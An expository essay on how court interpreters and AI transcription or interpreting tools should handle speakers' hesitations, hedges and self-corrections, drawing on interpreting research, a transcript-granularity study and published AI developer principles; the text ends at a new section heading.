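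Interpreters should convey a witness's tone in moderation. When a witness answers timidly, the interpreter should sound timid too, but acting out a witness's sobbing would draw attention and might make the emotion seem stronger than it was. Interpreters do not copy gestures. If a witness says "He hit me here" and points to her shoulder, the interpreter says the words without pointing, and the lawyer can describe the gesture for the record.

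Keeping a speaker's hesitations and self-corrections does not require translating word for word, which Washington's code calls inappropriate where it distorts the meaning. Some languages repeat a verb for emphasis rather than from hesitation, so an interpreter may render "she was talking and talking" as "she kept on talking". *On Verbatim* (Estrada, 2026), an article by a federally certified court interpreter, describes a capital murder trial in which a prosecution witness said that the victim "estaba agonizando". The interpreter first rendered this as "she was agonizing", but corrected the record after consulting a colleague, because the Spanish phrase just means that she was dying. The literal version could have suggested a torturous death, which might have made the crime seem worse.

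Estrada calls the standard "conceptual verbatim". The interpreter puts the ideas into natural English but keeps the hesitations, false starts, hedges and repetitions at the corresponding points in the sentence. This duty is stricter than the court reporter's in one respect, because the interpreter should also convey tone. If a witness answers with a disrespectful "yeah", the people in the courtroom should hear the disrespect from the interpreter, even though the typed record may not preserve it.

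### Why courts want the hesitations

The first of the Washington manual's two reasons for its rules is that the English record must reflect precisely what the witness said. Judges, jurors and lawyers who don't know the witness's language have to rely on the interpreter's version to decide how much to believe the witness, and normally only that version is written down.

Mikkelson (1998), in *Towards a Redefinition of the Role of the Court Interpreter*, shows what the record could lose. A witness says "I, well, I don't know", then "I suppose", and only then that he thinks he saw the man there. An interpreter who renders this as "I think I saw him there" keeps the claim and the last hedge but omits the first two steps the witness took to reach it. A defence lawyer would want to ask about all three.

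The second reason is that interpreting should put someone who speaks little English on an equal footing with a fluent speaker, without giving them an advantage. Mikkelson, who also wrote the original version of the California manual, gives the example of an illiterate defendant from the mountains of Laos. Through the interpreter, he should understand as much of the proceedings as an illiterate and isolated resident of the United States would, which may not be much. Similarly, a witness who would sound unsure in English should sound unsure through the interpreter.

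A court could meet the first aim without meeting the second. It could protect the record by keeping a recording of the Spanish, which an expert could check years later. But jurors form their impression of the witness during the testimony, and a recording they can't understand doesn't help them.

Mikkelson traces the demand for verbatim interpreting to the common-law trial, in which lawyers present spoken evidence to a jury. Courts in civil-law countries rely more on documents. This difference explains much of the American emphasis on a speaker's manner, but judges in other legal systems may also want interpreters to preserve it. In *Discourse Disfluencies in Bilingual Court Hearings*, Torstensson and Gawronska studied recordings from a Swedish district court, where the law also requires judges to decide cases after an oral hearing. In one recording, a judge told the interpreter that the court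 needed to know if the defendant was unsure or hesitating about where he had been, and added, "It is not up to you to make it clearer."

### Where interpreters may tidy

Conference interpreters work to a different standard. In *Resonances with Public Service Interpreting training* (2014), Malt, a working interpreter, cites a 1952 handbook that lets them "do somewhat better than the original". Malt also suggests that they may sometimes have reason to leave out hedges for style. People at a conference usually want a speaker's argument and seldom have to decide whether the speaker is telling the truth, so they lose little if the interpreter repairs a broken sentence.

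The habit is dangerous in court. Malt imagines a murder trial in which the interpreter normally works at conferences. The defendant admits to planning a burglary but denies meaning any harm, and says of the victim, "Probablemente se cayó al suelo" ("He probably fell to the ground"). If the interpreter left out "probably", the jury would hear "He fell to the ground", a definite statement that the defendant avoided making. According to Malt, deciding whether to keep such a word is easy, but it is hard to keep noticing, for hours, words that seem superfluous.

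A medical interpreter who smooths over a patient's repetitions does less harm than a court interpreter who does the same to a witness, because there is no jury and a doctor normally wants to find out what is wrong with patients rather than whether they are honest. But if a patient says "I think I took two tablets", the interpreter should keep "I think", because the doctor might want the tablets counted before giving another dose. The interpreter should also keep the correction in "one, no, two tablets" if the exact number matters.

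### What interpreters actually do

Miriam Shlesinger reported in 1991 that court interpreters tended to make ungrammatical speech grammatical. Their strongest tendency was to delete false starts, which sometimes removed a correction the speaker had apparently made on purpose.

Other interpreters make witnesses sound less sure. The linguist Susan Berk-Seligson recorded more than a hundred hours of Spanish and English court proceedings in the United States for *The Bilingual Courtroom*. In the testimony of 27 witnesses, the six interpreters tended to add hedges, hesitations and polite forms of address. When a lawyer asked what kind of house it was, one defendant answered in Spanish, "It's a small house." The interpreter said, "Well, it's a small house."

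Sandra Hale, an Australian researcher, found that interpreters in Spanish-English court cases tended to give the content of answers accurately but constantly altered the style, sometimes to the witness's benefit and sometimes not (*How faithfully do court interpreters render the style of non-English speaking witnesses' testimonies?*, 2002). Her review of the field, *Themes and methodological issues in Court Interpreting research*, describes her study of 1,379 answers from 17 Australian court cases. The English versions had considerably fewer repetitions, restarts, fillers and hedges than the Spanish originals, but considerably more hesitations and grammatical errors.

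So the interpreters removed many signs of the witness's thinking and added hesitations that probably reflected their own. A juror listening to the English would have heard plenty of disfluency, much of it unrelated to the witness. A court can't correct for this because the interpreters differed. Some consistently made witnesses sound more hesitant, others consistently made them sound less hesitant, and others did both with no clear pattern.

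Interpreting can also weaken lawyers' questions. "You made a report about this incident, did you not?" presses the witness to agree, but one interpreter turned it into the Spanish for "Did you make a report about this incident?", which only asks for information. In Hale's sample of 1,957 questions, 13 interpreters left out endings like "did you not?" 52 percent of the time. Not all of these omissions were mistakes, because some English endings express suspicion and no Spanish ending does. In those cases, starting the question with the Spanish for "So" can be more faithful. But interpreters also dropped "well", "now" and "you see" almost every time, although lawyers often use these words to pressure witnesses in cross-examination.

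Sometimes the interpreter fails to see that a repetition has a purpose. In one of Berk-Seligson's recordings, a defence lawyer asked "What was his destination?" a second time, and the interpreter pointed out that the question had already been translated. The lawyer replied, "Try again." Repeating a question is a common way to emphasize a point or see whether the answer changes.

Hale warns that researchers in this field often draw large conclusions from a few examples and tend to pick bad ones. A newer experiment, *Specialised Experts in Court* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by giving 50 Mandarin-English interpreters in Australia the same material, a simulated drug-trafficking trial over Zoom. Actors played the judge and lawyers in English, and the defendant answered in Mandarin. The researchers randomly assigned each interpreter to consecutive or simultaneous interpreting,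 and to video or sound alone. Two raters then scored how well each interpreter reproduced fillers, hedges, emotional or vulgar language, changes in politeness, lawyers' words such as "so" and "well", and the Mandarin particles that soften or strengthen a statement. Interpreters earned full credit for keeping the force of one of these features, partial credit for weakening it, and none for dropping or distorting it.

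Interpreters who worked consecutively reproduced manner better than those who worked simultaneously (p = .003). The average score was also higher with video than with sound alone. The article describes this second difference as not significant, but its table gives p = .016, which would normally count as significant. Some interpreters still said they concentrated better without video.

More experienced interpreters also did better, with correlations of .38 for lawyers' questions and .44 for the defendant's answers. Neither specialized training nor level of certification was clearly linked to the scores, but 48 of the 50 interpreters held the same certificate, so the study could hardly have detected an effect of certification. The results for fillers also need some caution, because the raters counted an "um" only if it signalled hesitation or thought and ignored it if the speaker was just holding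 the turn. Clark and Fox Tree's critics would doubt that anyone can reliably make this distinction by ear.

Of the interpreters, 82 percent said they would reproduce such features. One with the lower certificate admitted to leaving out many of the "likes" and "uhs" because it wasn't clear that they mattered. Another kept every "um" after seeing barristers use them to press a witness harder. Most of these interpreters evidently accept the rule, so when they fail to follow it, it is probably because they find it hard.

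### Whether faithful rendering is feasible

The Swedish hearing shows how hard it can be to reproduce a speaker's repetitions. The defendant, a Polish man accused of shoplifting, was obviously stressed. He spoke fast and constantly corrected and repeated himself. His turns were 30 to 40 percent longer than the Swedish versions, and the judge noticed. When the interpreter explained that the man repeated himself, the judge said the interpreter should repeat it too. The interpreter objected, "I can not stutter," and the judge agreed that this was not the request.

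Torstensson and Gawronska suggest that what the interpreter rendered in Swedish as "and then we went from the car to the shop" could have been something like "we left the car and the shop, we went to the shop", with several more false starts around it. The interpreter argued that he had left out nothing important. He had told the court, only more fluently, that the defendant looked at two cans of shaving foam and didn't know whether he wanted to take them. His defence is reasonable in that he kept the doubt the defendant put into words. But the judge had asked about doubt that showed only in the defendant's hesitation, and the court could not hear that in the fluent version.

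Jieun Lee's *Translatability of speech style in court interpreting* (2011) tests whether interpreters can do what the codes require. Lee examined real courtroom examinations and had experienced conference interpreters and translators produce their own versions of witness speech. Lee found that faithfully rendering hesitations, repetitions, incoherence and non-standard language was extremely demanding, both because of time pressure and because of differences between languages, which more time would not remove. Lee also argued that any rendition is inevitably the interpreter's own product, because it depends on how the interpreter understood the original.

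A Mandarin speaker can soften a statement by ending it with the particle "ba", which has no matching particle in English. An interpreter who leaves it out makes the speaker sound firmer, while one who translates it as "I suppose" keeps the softening but seems to be adding a hedge much like the "I think" that the codes forbid interpreters to add. The "I suppose" does translate something the speaker said, but only a person who knows Mandarin can check that.

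Defenders of the codes can reply that the codes don't require perfection. Under Washington's code, interpreters should be as faithful as reasonably possible, and under its manual, they should include repetitions to the best of their ability. Mikkelson similarly says that interpreters must account for every element of meaning, which is different from finding an equivalent for every word. This answers the objection that the rule is impossible to follow, but if an interpreter omits a hesitation, nobody in the courtroom can tell whether English had no way to express it or the interpreter was tired.

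An earlier experiment by Hale, published in 2004, offers better evidence that the effort can succeed. Spanish speakers rated four Spanish-speaking witnesses after hearing their original testimony. English speakers rated them after hearing the court interpreter's version, a polished version without hesitations and hedges, or an accurate version that copied each witness's style as closely as possible. The accurate version led to almost the same ratings as the original.

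So a rendition can give English speakers much the same impression of a witness that Spanish speakers get. However, the accurate version was prepared for the study, so the experiment doesn't show that a court interpreter can produce one live. It also covers only four witnesses and one language pair, and Hale asks for larger studies with other pairs. Lee's objection therefore partly holds. The goal makes sense for Spanish and English, but nobody has shown how close interpreters can come to it at the speed of a trial or between less similar languages.

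Courts can make the task easier by improving interpreters' working conditions. The Washington manual reports a pilot study of experienced conference interpreters who worked simultaneously for an hour. They made 11 errors of meaning in the first 15 minutes and 32 in the last 15, and the errors began well before they noticed any. Washington now requires a team of two when a job will probably involve more than an hour of simultaneous interpreting or two hours of consecutive. The study counted errors of meaning, but interpreters presumably lose small signs of manner sooner, because under strain they tend to protect the content first. One of Yi and colleagues' simultaneous interpreters said the features went by in a split second and there wasn't time to capture everything.

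Consecutive interpreting relieves some of that strain but takes longer. The same script took 15 to 20 minutes with simultaneous interpreting and 40 to 45 minutes with consecutive. *Consecutive Interpreting at the Witness Stand* (2021), a paper from NAJIT, the American association of judiciary interpreters, recommends consecutive for witnesses, partly because simultaneous is more likely to lose the non-verbal parts of a lawyer's question. The Washington manual, though, suggests switching to simultaneous when speech is too rambling for anyone to hold in memory, and the Swedish interpreter moved toward simultaneous after the judge's complaint. The two recommendations are compatible if the choice depends on the length of the speaker's turns. Turns in the Australian experiment averaged 21 words, short enough to remember with hesitations included, whereas the Polish defendant hardly paused at all.

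### How mock jurors react

Interpreters first had reason to worry about style because of American research on English-speaking witnesses. William O'Barr and colleagues compared testimony that had the same content but differed in how often the speaker used hesitations, hedges, fillers, openings such as "well", and overly polite forms. Mock jurors found witnesses who used many of these features significantly less credible, competent, intelligent and trustworthy. O'Barr's group called this style "powerless", partly because most people who spoke that way were working-class and most who avoided it were professionals.

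Berk-Seligson tested whether an interpreter could produce the same effect. In one experiment, mock jurors heard a witness whose Spanish contained many hedges, followed by an English interpretation that either kept or dropped them. Jurors who heard the hedges in English judged the witness significantly more negatively. *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (2002) describes another experiment, in which the interpreter either kept or left out the witness's polite forms of address. Jurors as a whole found the witness more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy when the interpreter kept them. An interpreter who turns "No" into "No, sir" may therefore give the witness an advantage that the other side has good reason to object to. The Open University's *Exploring languages and cultures* reports American research in which jurors thought better of witnesses whose interpreters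 made their speech more formal, and generally less of those whose interpreters put their words into the passive voice.

Spanish-speaking jurors reacted differently. Their ratings did not change significantly with the hedges, and the polite forms improved their view of the witness's competence and intelligence but not of how convincing or trustworthy the witness was. Berk-Seligson suggested that hedging is more acceptable in Spanish-speaking cultures. Hale offers the simpler explanation that these jurors could understand the witness directly and may have ignored the interpreter. Their ratings would then hardly differ, because the Spanish was the same in both versions. Hale's own Spanish-speaking participants heard the testimony only in Spanish, and their ratings did not support the idea that hedging does less harm in that language. Preliminary laboratory work reported in the American Psychological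 Association's Monitor on Psychology (2012) also suggests that bilingual jurors rely on the original Spanish.

In Hale's experiment, the polished version received significantly better ratings for credibility, competence and intelligence than any other, including the Spanish original. Three of the four real court interpreters had also raised their witness's ratings, especially for credibility. The fourth had lowered them, and the transcripts showed that this interpreter had added hesitations and ungrammatical phrases. Hale argues that jurors respond to the accumulation of such features more than to any one of them, which supports the earlier concern that small deletions add up.

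Jurors could rate a witness lower and still vote the same way, so Hosch, Mendoza and colleagues (2000), in *Well…ah…*, asked Hispanic mock jurors for a verdict. A prosecution witness testified either in English or in Spanish with an English interpretation, and either hedged and hesitated throughout or did neither. When the testimony was interpreted, jurors convicted the defendant in 47 percent of cases if the witness did not hedge or hesitate, and in 34 percent if he did. The language of the testimony made no difference to verdicts.

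The effect of the hesitations also depended on the juror's dominant language. Some jurors may have been listening to the witness and others to the interpreter, so the two combined percentages poorly predict how a jury that knew no Spanish would react. The witness also hedged and hesitated in the same condition, so the results don't show how much the "uh"s contributed apart from the "I think"s. Despite these limits, this is the most direct evidence that a speaker's manner can change what a recipient decides.

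An interpreter may affect how jurors see a witness in ways unrelated to the manner of the testimony. For *Mock jurors' perceptions of children testifying via a language interpreter* (2022), 302 English speakers and 464 Spanish speakers listened to interviews with a child of 7 and an adolescent of 14, half of them through an interpreter. Even verbatim interpreting changed how listeners saw the young witnesses. In *Defending Yourself Through Someone Else*, by contrast, mock jurors who watched a defendant testify through an interpreter saw him no differently from those who watched him testify in English. *Interpreting accent in the courtroom* found that listeners rated a witness more favourably when the interpreter had a foreign accent. These results are too inconsistent to predict how an interpreter's presence will affect a particular witness, but they suggest that even perfect wording can't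 guarantee that jurors will judge interpreted witnesses the same way as others.

Given the 13-point difference in convictions in Hosch's experiment, an interpreter who removed the prosecution witness's hedges as a courtesy would have put the defendant at greater risk of conviction. Removing a defence witness's hedges would presumably have helped the defendant. In either case, the interpreter would have favoured the side that called the witness, without anyone in the courtroom noticing.

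The trial was simulated and the researchers varied only how the witness spoke, so the experiment can't show which conviction rate was closer to the truth. Jurors who were less willing to convict on hedged testimony may have been reasoning well. Gustafsson and colleagues found that delays and hedges were the best signs that an eyewitness had a detail wrong, so a jury that never hears them may convict on a memory the witness hardly trusted. But people also hedge out of politeness, habit or fear of the courtroom, and if O'Barr's group was right about social class, some jurors find witnesses less credible because they talk like working-class people. Interpreters can't tell these cases apart, and the codes don't require them to. A witness who hedges by habit will lose some credibility when interpreted faithfully, just as an English-speaking witness with the same habit would.

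## Deciding how much to keep, and who decides

Court codes require interpreters to keep a speaker's hesitations and leave the jury to judge them. Most AI intermediaries have no such code, so whoever builds a captioning service or dictation app must decide whether it keeps everything, removes hesitations and self-corrections, or lets people choose, and each option is defensible.

### The case for keeping everything

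A recipient often knows things about the speaker that an intermediary can't. A dispatcher who has taken calls from the same warehouse worker for years may know that this worker says "uh" before every answer but hardly ever says "no, sorry". That dispatcher can ignore the "uh" but has reason to call and check when the worker makes a correction. An intermediary new to the worker can't know this, so it makes sense to pass everything on and let the dispatcher interpret it.

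Deletion is also hard to undo, because a reader can skip a useless "uh" but can't restore one that the intermediary removed. In *SpeechSpectrum* (2026), Choi, Teleki and colleagues complain that speech-to-text vendors already decide how much of people's speech to keep, and that few let users see or change that decision. Deaf and hard-of-hearing readers may lose the most, because the disfluencies in a transcript convey some of the emotion that other people hear in the voice.

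All of this assumes that recipients interpret hesitation well, which is doubtful. Mock jurors thought less of witnesses for a style of speech that partly reflects social class. Written hesitations may also mislead more than spoken ones, because listeners seldom notice filled pauses but readers see every "uh" in print. A verbatim transcript therefore probably makes most people look more hesitant than they sounded.

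### The case for cleaning

The obvious reason to clean a transcript is to make it easier to read, since a ten-minute phone call contains about seventy disfluencies. In Choi and colleagues' study, a medical expert didn't want to dig through verbatim dialogue for a quick piece of information, and a speech recognition expert said exact wording rarely mattered when reading a transcript.

Speakers have a better reason. The worker who said "ten, no, sorry, about half past ten" made clear which time to use. Someone typing the same message could delete "ten" before anyone saw it, and it seems unfair to make people who dictate send their drafts too. Choi and colleagues add that speakers often pick a word because it comes to mind easily, so an exact transcript can preserve one that doesn't quite match what they meant. That is a good reason to let speakers revise a transcript, but a poor reason to have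 software revise it unasked, since the software would have to guess the better word.

Cleaning a transcript also gives prejudiced readers fewer cues to act on. If a hiring manager will read twenty interview transcripts, removing the "um"s makes it harder to reject a candidate for sounding nervous.

However, cleaning introduces its own prejudices, because somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. Some dialects use double negatives, and a program that "corrects" one by dropping a "not" can reverse the meaning of a legal statement. Cleaning can also hurt the speaker it was meant to help, because an exact "10:30" can make the worker's good estimate look like a mistake. Cleaning helps speakers only if it leaves their claims exactly as firm as they made them.

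### Letting users choose

Choi and colleagues would let the user decide how much to keep. They arrange the possible transcripts of the same speech along a scale, from a record of how the speaker sounded down to a few keywords. Every version has to follow from what the speaker said, with nothing added. The table shows how the worker's answer might read at each of the scale's eight reference points.

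| Point on the scale | What it does | The worker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paralinguistic | Adds notes on tone, pace and sounds such as laughter | "I, uh [drawn out], I think he left at ten, no, sorry [hurried], about *half past* ten." |
| Verbatim | Keeps every word and disfluency | "I, uh, I think he left at ten, no, sorry, about half past ten." |
| Selective | Keeps only the kinds of disfluency the user picks, here corrections | "I think he left at ten, no, sorry, about half past ten." |
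| Non-verbatim | Removes disfluencies | "I think he left at about half past ten." |
| Standardized | Also turns forms such as "gonna" into standard ones | The same, as the answer has no such forms |
| Enhanced | Improves wording and structure | "I believe he left at approximately 10:30." |
| Bullet points | Lists the main information | "Left about 10:30" |
| Keywords | Gives only the essential terms | "left, 10:30" |

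In this version, "I think" disappears at the bullet-point level and "about" at the keyword level. A different program could easily drop both at an earlier level, and no one could tell from the level's name.

To find out what people want, the researchers showed 52 participants four of these versions of a legal deposition, a nurse's dictation and a business meeting. For each of six questions, participants chose the version that best helped them answer it. The researchers then gave the same questions to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, and told it to answer as each of the 52 participants three times. The headcounts below follow from the paper's test statistics.

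| Question | Participants' favourite | How many of the 52 chose it | GPT-5.1's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the defendant seem confident about the details of the crash? | Verbatim | 25 | Verbatim |
| What led up to the crash? | Bullet points | 30 | Enhanced |
| What are the patient's main symptoms? | Bullet points | 30 | Bullet points |
| Has the chest pain lasted exactly three days? | Non-verbatim and enhanced, tied | 15 each | Verbatim and enhanced, nearly tied |
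| Will the team meet its December deadline? | Enhanced | 24 | Bullet points |
| What are the action items? | Bullet points | 40 | Bullet points |

People wanted different versions for different tasks, even within one profession. A judge assessing whether a witness sounded sure needs a different transcript from a judge establishing the order of events. Choi and colleagues therefore recommend setting defaults by task rather than by profession, and letting users change them.

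The chest pain question is the closest to the problem of the worker's "about", because its answer depends on whether "three days" was exact. Participants' choices were so evenly spread that they could have been random, and 11 people preferred bullet points. Those 11 would have relied on whoever wrote the bullets to keep any sign that the figure was approximate. Being able to choose a version does little for readers who can't tell what each one leaves out. The researchers suspect that users may not know which version suits such a task, and suggest that software should offer examples and guidance.

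According to the study's abstract, user control better supported people's tasks, but participants only said which version they found most helpful. Nobody checked whether they got the answers right with it. Participants also came from the researchers' academic and professional networks, so other readers might choose differently.

GPT-5.1's most common answer matched the participants' on three of the six questions, but its answers were much more uniform. All 156 of its answers about symptoms were "bullet points", which 30 of the 52 people chose. About nine in ten of its answers about the December deadline were also "bullet points", which at most 11 people preferred. Changing the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, made little difference.

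Some of this uniformity probably came from the prompts, which described each participant only by whether they worked in speech recognition, worked in science or engineering, and had legal or medical expertise. Those details allow at most twelve different profiles, while the real participants differed in many other ways. A newer model given richer descriptions might do better. Still, a developer who sets defaults by asking a language model what people want is likely to learn of one popular option and miss the many people who want something else.

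In all six scenarios, participants also took the role of a reader (a judge, a doctor or a team leader), never that of a speaker such as the nurse or the defendant. "Let the user choose" therefore works well when one person both speaks and reads, but otherwise someone has to decide whether the speaker or the reader is the user.

### When the speaker and the recipient want different things

The worker may want "ten" removed, while the dispatcher may want to know the worker said it. Two AI developers have published principles that are relevant to such conflicts.

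*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It distinguishes principals, whose instructions carry weight, from other people whose interests Claude should still consider. When Claude translates for someone, the person who wants the translation is a principal and the other party is not. It also says that in a negotiation Claude should be "honest and considerate" toward the other party without representing that party's interests. It gives this as an example of how to treat people who aren't principals, so it presumably applies to translation too.

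If the worker uses Claude to talk to a dispatcher in another language, the worker is the principal and may ask for a clean version. Claude can leave out the "uh" without misleading anybody. If Claude left out "about" on its own initiative, it would mislead the dispatcher and misrepresent the worker. Only the worker may decide to give a firmer answer.

If the dispatcher is the one who wants the translation, the dispatcher is the principal and can ask for every stumble to be kept. Claude should at least warn the worker, out of consideration, that the stumbles will be relayed. Claude no longer has to treat the worker's requests to the interpreter, such as "Don't tell them I said ten", as instructions. But it has to relay a retraction such as "Forget what I told you about the courier" whoever the principal is, because the worker wants the dispatcher to hear it.

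The decision is harder when a hospital supplies an interpreting system for a doctor and a patient. In the constitution's terms, the hospital is an operator, a business that sets Claude up for others, and the doctor and patient could both count as users. The translation example has only one person seeking the translation, so it doesn't settle what Claude should do if the patient wants a tidy version and the doctor wants the original. The hospital could decide, since Claude should generally follow an operator's instructions if they plausibly serve a legitimate business purpose. An instruction to remove "um" from captions would easily qualify, but one to remove "I think" from "I think I took two tablets" should not, because operators get less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows.

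OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), faithfulness to human intent is now the foundation, alongside harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Developers direct each application within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model's work within the developer's limits.

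The decision is difficult for an intermediary because two people's intentions are involved. The user's come first, but the other person's interests seem to fall under care, which includes attention to everyone affected and respect for professional norms. A court interpreter's code is one such norm, so a model interpreting in court would have a reason to follow it even if nobody mentioned it. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model has done, which suggests that it should label a cleaned transcript as cleaned.

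The revised Model Spec, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and against treating a prediction of what the user might decide as a decision already made. If a model predicts that the worker would rather sound confident, it could suggest dropping "I think", but it shouldn't drop the words and send the message. Mowshowitz also reports that when a request is ambiguous, the model should cover each possibility if it can, and check with the user when needed. A clean line with the original attached would cover both possibilities.

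How much to keep depends largely on whether a hesitation counts as a matter of style or truthfulness. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the revision, context alone could change defaults on tone and style, but only an explicit instruction could change defaults on truthfulness. Mowshowitz says these two levels remain. So if a user always writes brisk messages, a model can take that as permission to drop "uh" but not "about". "I think" is harder to classify because the model first has to work out whether it expresses doubt or is only polite.

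Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes one of the Spec's new examples. A user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant, and the model should leave out a pregnancy the user mentioned in another conversation. This answer is right but obvious. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are too obvious to teach anyone what to do in difficult cases.

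A harder case would be a user who dictates, "I'm pregnant, no, leave that out, could we go somewhere without raw fish?" Relaying this verbatim would be a serious betrayal. Now suppose the same sentence is in a recording that a colleague uploads for a summary. In the previous version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave quoted text and audio inside a message no authority unless someone with authority granted it, and Mowshowitz finds the chain of command basically unchanged. "Leave that out" would therefore be an instruction in the first case but only part of the material in the second. The speaker wants privacy just as much in both cases, so in the second the model would have to respect that wish out of care for the speaker rather than obedience.

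Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Even a model that followed either company's principles perfectly would have to choose between two users who disagree. One reasonable approach is to look at what the speaker is doing. Someone composing a message is its author and may withdraw anything before it goes out. Someone giving information that others will rely on, such as a witness or a patient, has less claim to hide a first answer, because the recipient may need it to judge the second. The intermediary should not make speakers in either role sound surer than they were.

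### Speakers whose hesitations are involuntary

People who stutter usually know what they want to say, but they repeat or stretch sounds or get stuck on them. Aphasia, most often caused by a stroke, makes it hard to find words or put sentences together. Someone using a second language may just be searching for a word. For all these speakers, hesitation is poor evidence of whether they are sure of their facts.

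Readers may mistake a stutter for doubt. One of Choi and colleagues' participants, explaining why some questions need a verbatim transcript, mentioned stuttering together with "I think" as a clue to how certain someone is. The participant probably meant ordinary stumbling, but that can look the same as a stutter on paper. A verbatim transcript of a job interview could therefore harm a candidate who stutters, both by suggesting doubts the candidate didn't have and by revealing the stutter to everyone who reads the file, including people who never met the candidate.

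In other situations, removing a stutter can insult the speaker. Someone who records an oral history or gives a talk about stuttering may want the stutter transcribed, and an editor who removes it treats that person's normal speech as unfit to print. A speech therapist may need every repetition to diagnose a fluency disorder. Since one person may feel respected by a transcript that keeps the stutter and another may feel exposed by it, the best policy is to ask the speaker.

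If that isn't possible, a reasonable default is to leave out repeated sounds and blocks but keep hedges, corrections and retractions. Washington's court interpreters similarly don't imitate a stutter. This default can fail because some people who stutter switch to an easier word when they feel themselves getting stuck. "He left on Tues-, the day after Monday" looks like a correction, although the speaker never changed their mind. An intermediary also shouldn't add a note that the speaker stutters, because the note would be a guess at a diagnosis and would disclose the stutter that the editing was meant to keep private.

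When a speaker has aphasia, the main danger of cleaning up their speech is guessing at what they meant. Someone trying to say "van" might say, "The car, no, the, the big one, for boxes." An intermediary that relays this as "the van" is probably right, but it has supplied a word the speaker never found. It would be better to offer "van" and let the speaker accept or reject it. If the speaker is no longer there, the recipient should get "not the car, the big one for boxes", which keeps everything the speaker managed to express. Speech recognizers also make more errors with impaired speech, so a fluent sentence may contain words the speaker didn't say.

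Pauses in a second language are usually safe to remove, since they tend to come from difficulty with the language rather than doubt about the facts. Hedges should stay even if "maybe" is the only one the speaker knows, because an intermediary can't tell a limited vocabulary from real uncertainty. Correcting grammar can change the meaning. "He leave at ten" could mean that the courier left at ten today or that he leaves at ten every day, and changing it to "He left at ten" removes the second possibility. If the system handles the speaker's first language well, it can avoid much of the problem by offering to interpret from that language instead.

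### Five questions to ask in order

An intermediary can work through most cases by asking the following questions about each marker.

1. What will the recipient decide? A dispatcher who only wants to know whether the van has gone needs "yes". A dispatcher who will charge the courier firm for leaving late needs the time, how exact it is and where it came from.
2. Would removing the marker change what the speaker claims or how firmly? If so, the intermediary should keep it, or keep its meaning in other words. A speaker who is composing a message can still choose to remove it.
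3. Has the recipient already heard or read the withdrawn words? If live captions have shown "ten", they also have to show "no, sorry" and the new time, or the recipient is left with the mistake. If "ten" hasn't gone out yet, the intermediary can drop it together with "no, sorry", unless the decision in question 1 could depend on the rejected answer.
4. Can the recipient consult the original? A recording makes deletion safer, but only if the clean version gives the recipient a reason to play it. A small mark beside a corrected time, linked to the right moment in the audio, is enough.
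5. Should the intermediary ask? Asking is worthwhile when the answer could change the decision, the speaker is still available and the question won't disrupt the conversation.

Suppose the dispatcher will charge a fee if the van left after 10:15. The intermediary has to keep "I think" and "about". It could normally drop "ten" because the dispatcher hasn't heard it, but here ten and half past ten fall on opposite sides of the limit. The intermediary should relay "I think he left at about half past ten" and note that the worker first said ten. If the worker is still on the line, asking "Did you see a clock?" would help more than choosing between transcripts.

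### How likely a marker has to be to matter

After these questions, it will still be unclear whether to keep some markers, usually an "um" or a long pause that doesn't change the claim but might be informative to the recipient. The decision depends on how likely the marker is to matter and whether wrongly removing it would be worse than wrongly keeping it.

Let *p* be the probability that the marker matters to the recipient's decision. Let *K* be the cost of keeping a marker that turns out to be noise, and *D* the cost of dropping one that turns out to have meaning. Keeping the marker is a mistake only if it is noise, so the expected cost of keeping it is (1 − *p*)*K*. Dropping it is a mistake only if it matters, so the expected cost of dropping it is *pD*. The intermediary should keep the marker when dropping would cost more:

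*pD* > (1 − *p*)*K*, which rearranges to *p* > *K* / (*K* + *D*).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so the units don't matter. The values below are illustrative, not measured. The last two columns apply the thresholds to an "uh" with a 5 percent chance of mattering and a long "um" with a 40 percent chance.

| Setting | *K* | *D* | Keep the marker if *p* is above | The "uh" | The "um" |
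|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony | 1 | 50 | 2% | Keep | Keep |
| Captions | 1 | 2 | 33% | Drop | Keep |
| Dictated message | 5 | 1 | 83% | Drop | Drop |

In testimony, almost any chance that an "uh" carries meaning is enough reason to keep it, because removing it could affect a verdict and keeping a needless one takes only a moment of the jury's time. In a dictated message, stray hesitations would embarrass the sender, and the recipient rarely needs them. The *D* of 1 assumes that the marker doesn't affect the claim. Dropping "about" from a dictated delivery time could do far more harm, which is why the second question comes before the arithmetic.

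If the speaker's answer would settle whether a marker matters, asking is worthwhile when it would do less harm than the expected harm of keeping the marker, (1 − *p*)*K*, or of dropping it, *pD*, whichever is smaller. For a marker in a dictated message with a 50 percent chance of mattering, the expected harm is 2.5 from keeping it and 0.5 from dropping it. If interrupting the sender would do more than 0.5 in harm, the app should drop the marker without asking.

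An available recording lowers *D*. If readers of testimony would check the audio in four out of five cases where a missing marker mattered, and checking took almost no effort, *D* would fall from 50 to 10 and the threshold would rise from about 2 to 9 percent. If nothing in the transcript showed that anything was missing, almost nobody would check and *D* would stay near 50.

The formula treats each marker separately, which can go wrong in a long passage. One "uh" is easy to read past, but seventy make a page tiring, so *K* rises as they accumulate. *D* can rise too, since small deletions add up. So a careful intermediary would also compare the whole cleaned passage with the original.

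The harms also fall on different people. In the job interview, suppose that a needless repetition does the recruiter 1 unit of harm in reading effort and a missing sign of doubt does 2. The threshold is then 33 percent, the same as for captions. If the candidate stutters and each repetition on the page also does the candidate 17 units of harm through lost privacy and unfair judgment, *K* becomes 18 and the threshold rises to 90 percent. A company that builds the tool for recruiters and counts only the harm to them would keep many repetitions that it would remove if it also counted the harm to the candidate.

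## Translating live speech

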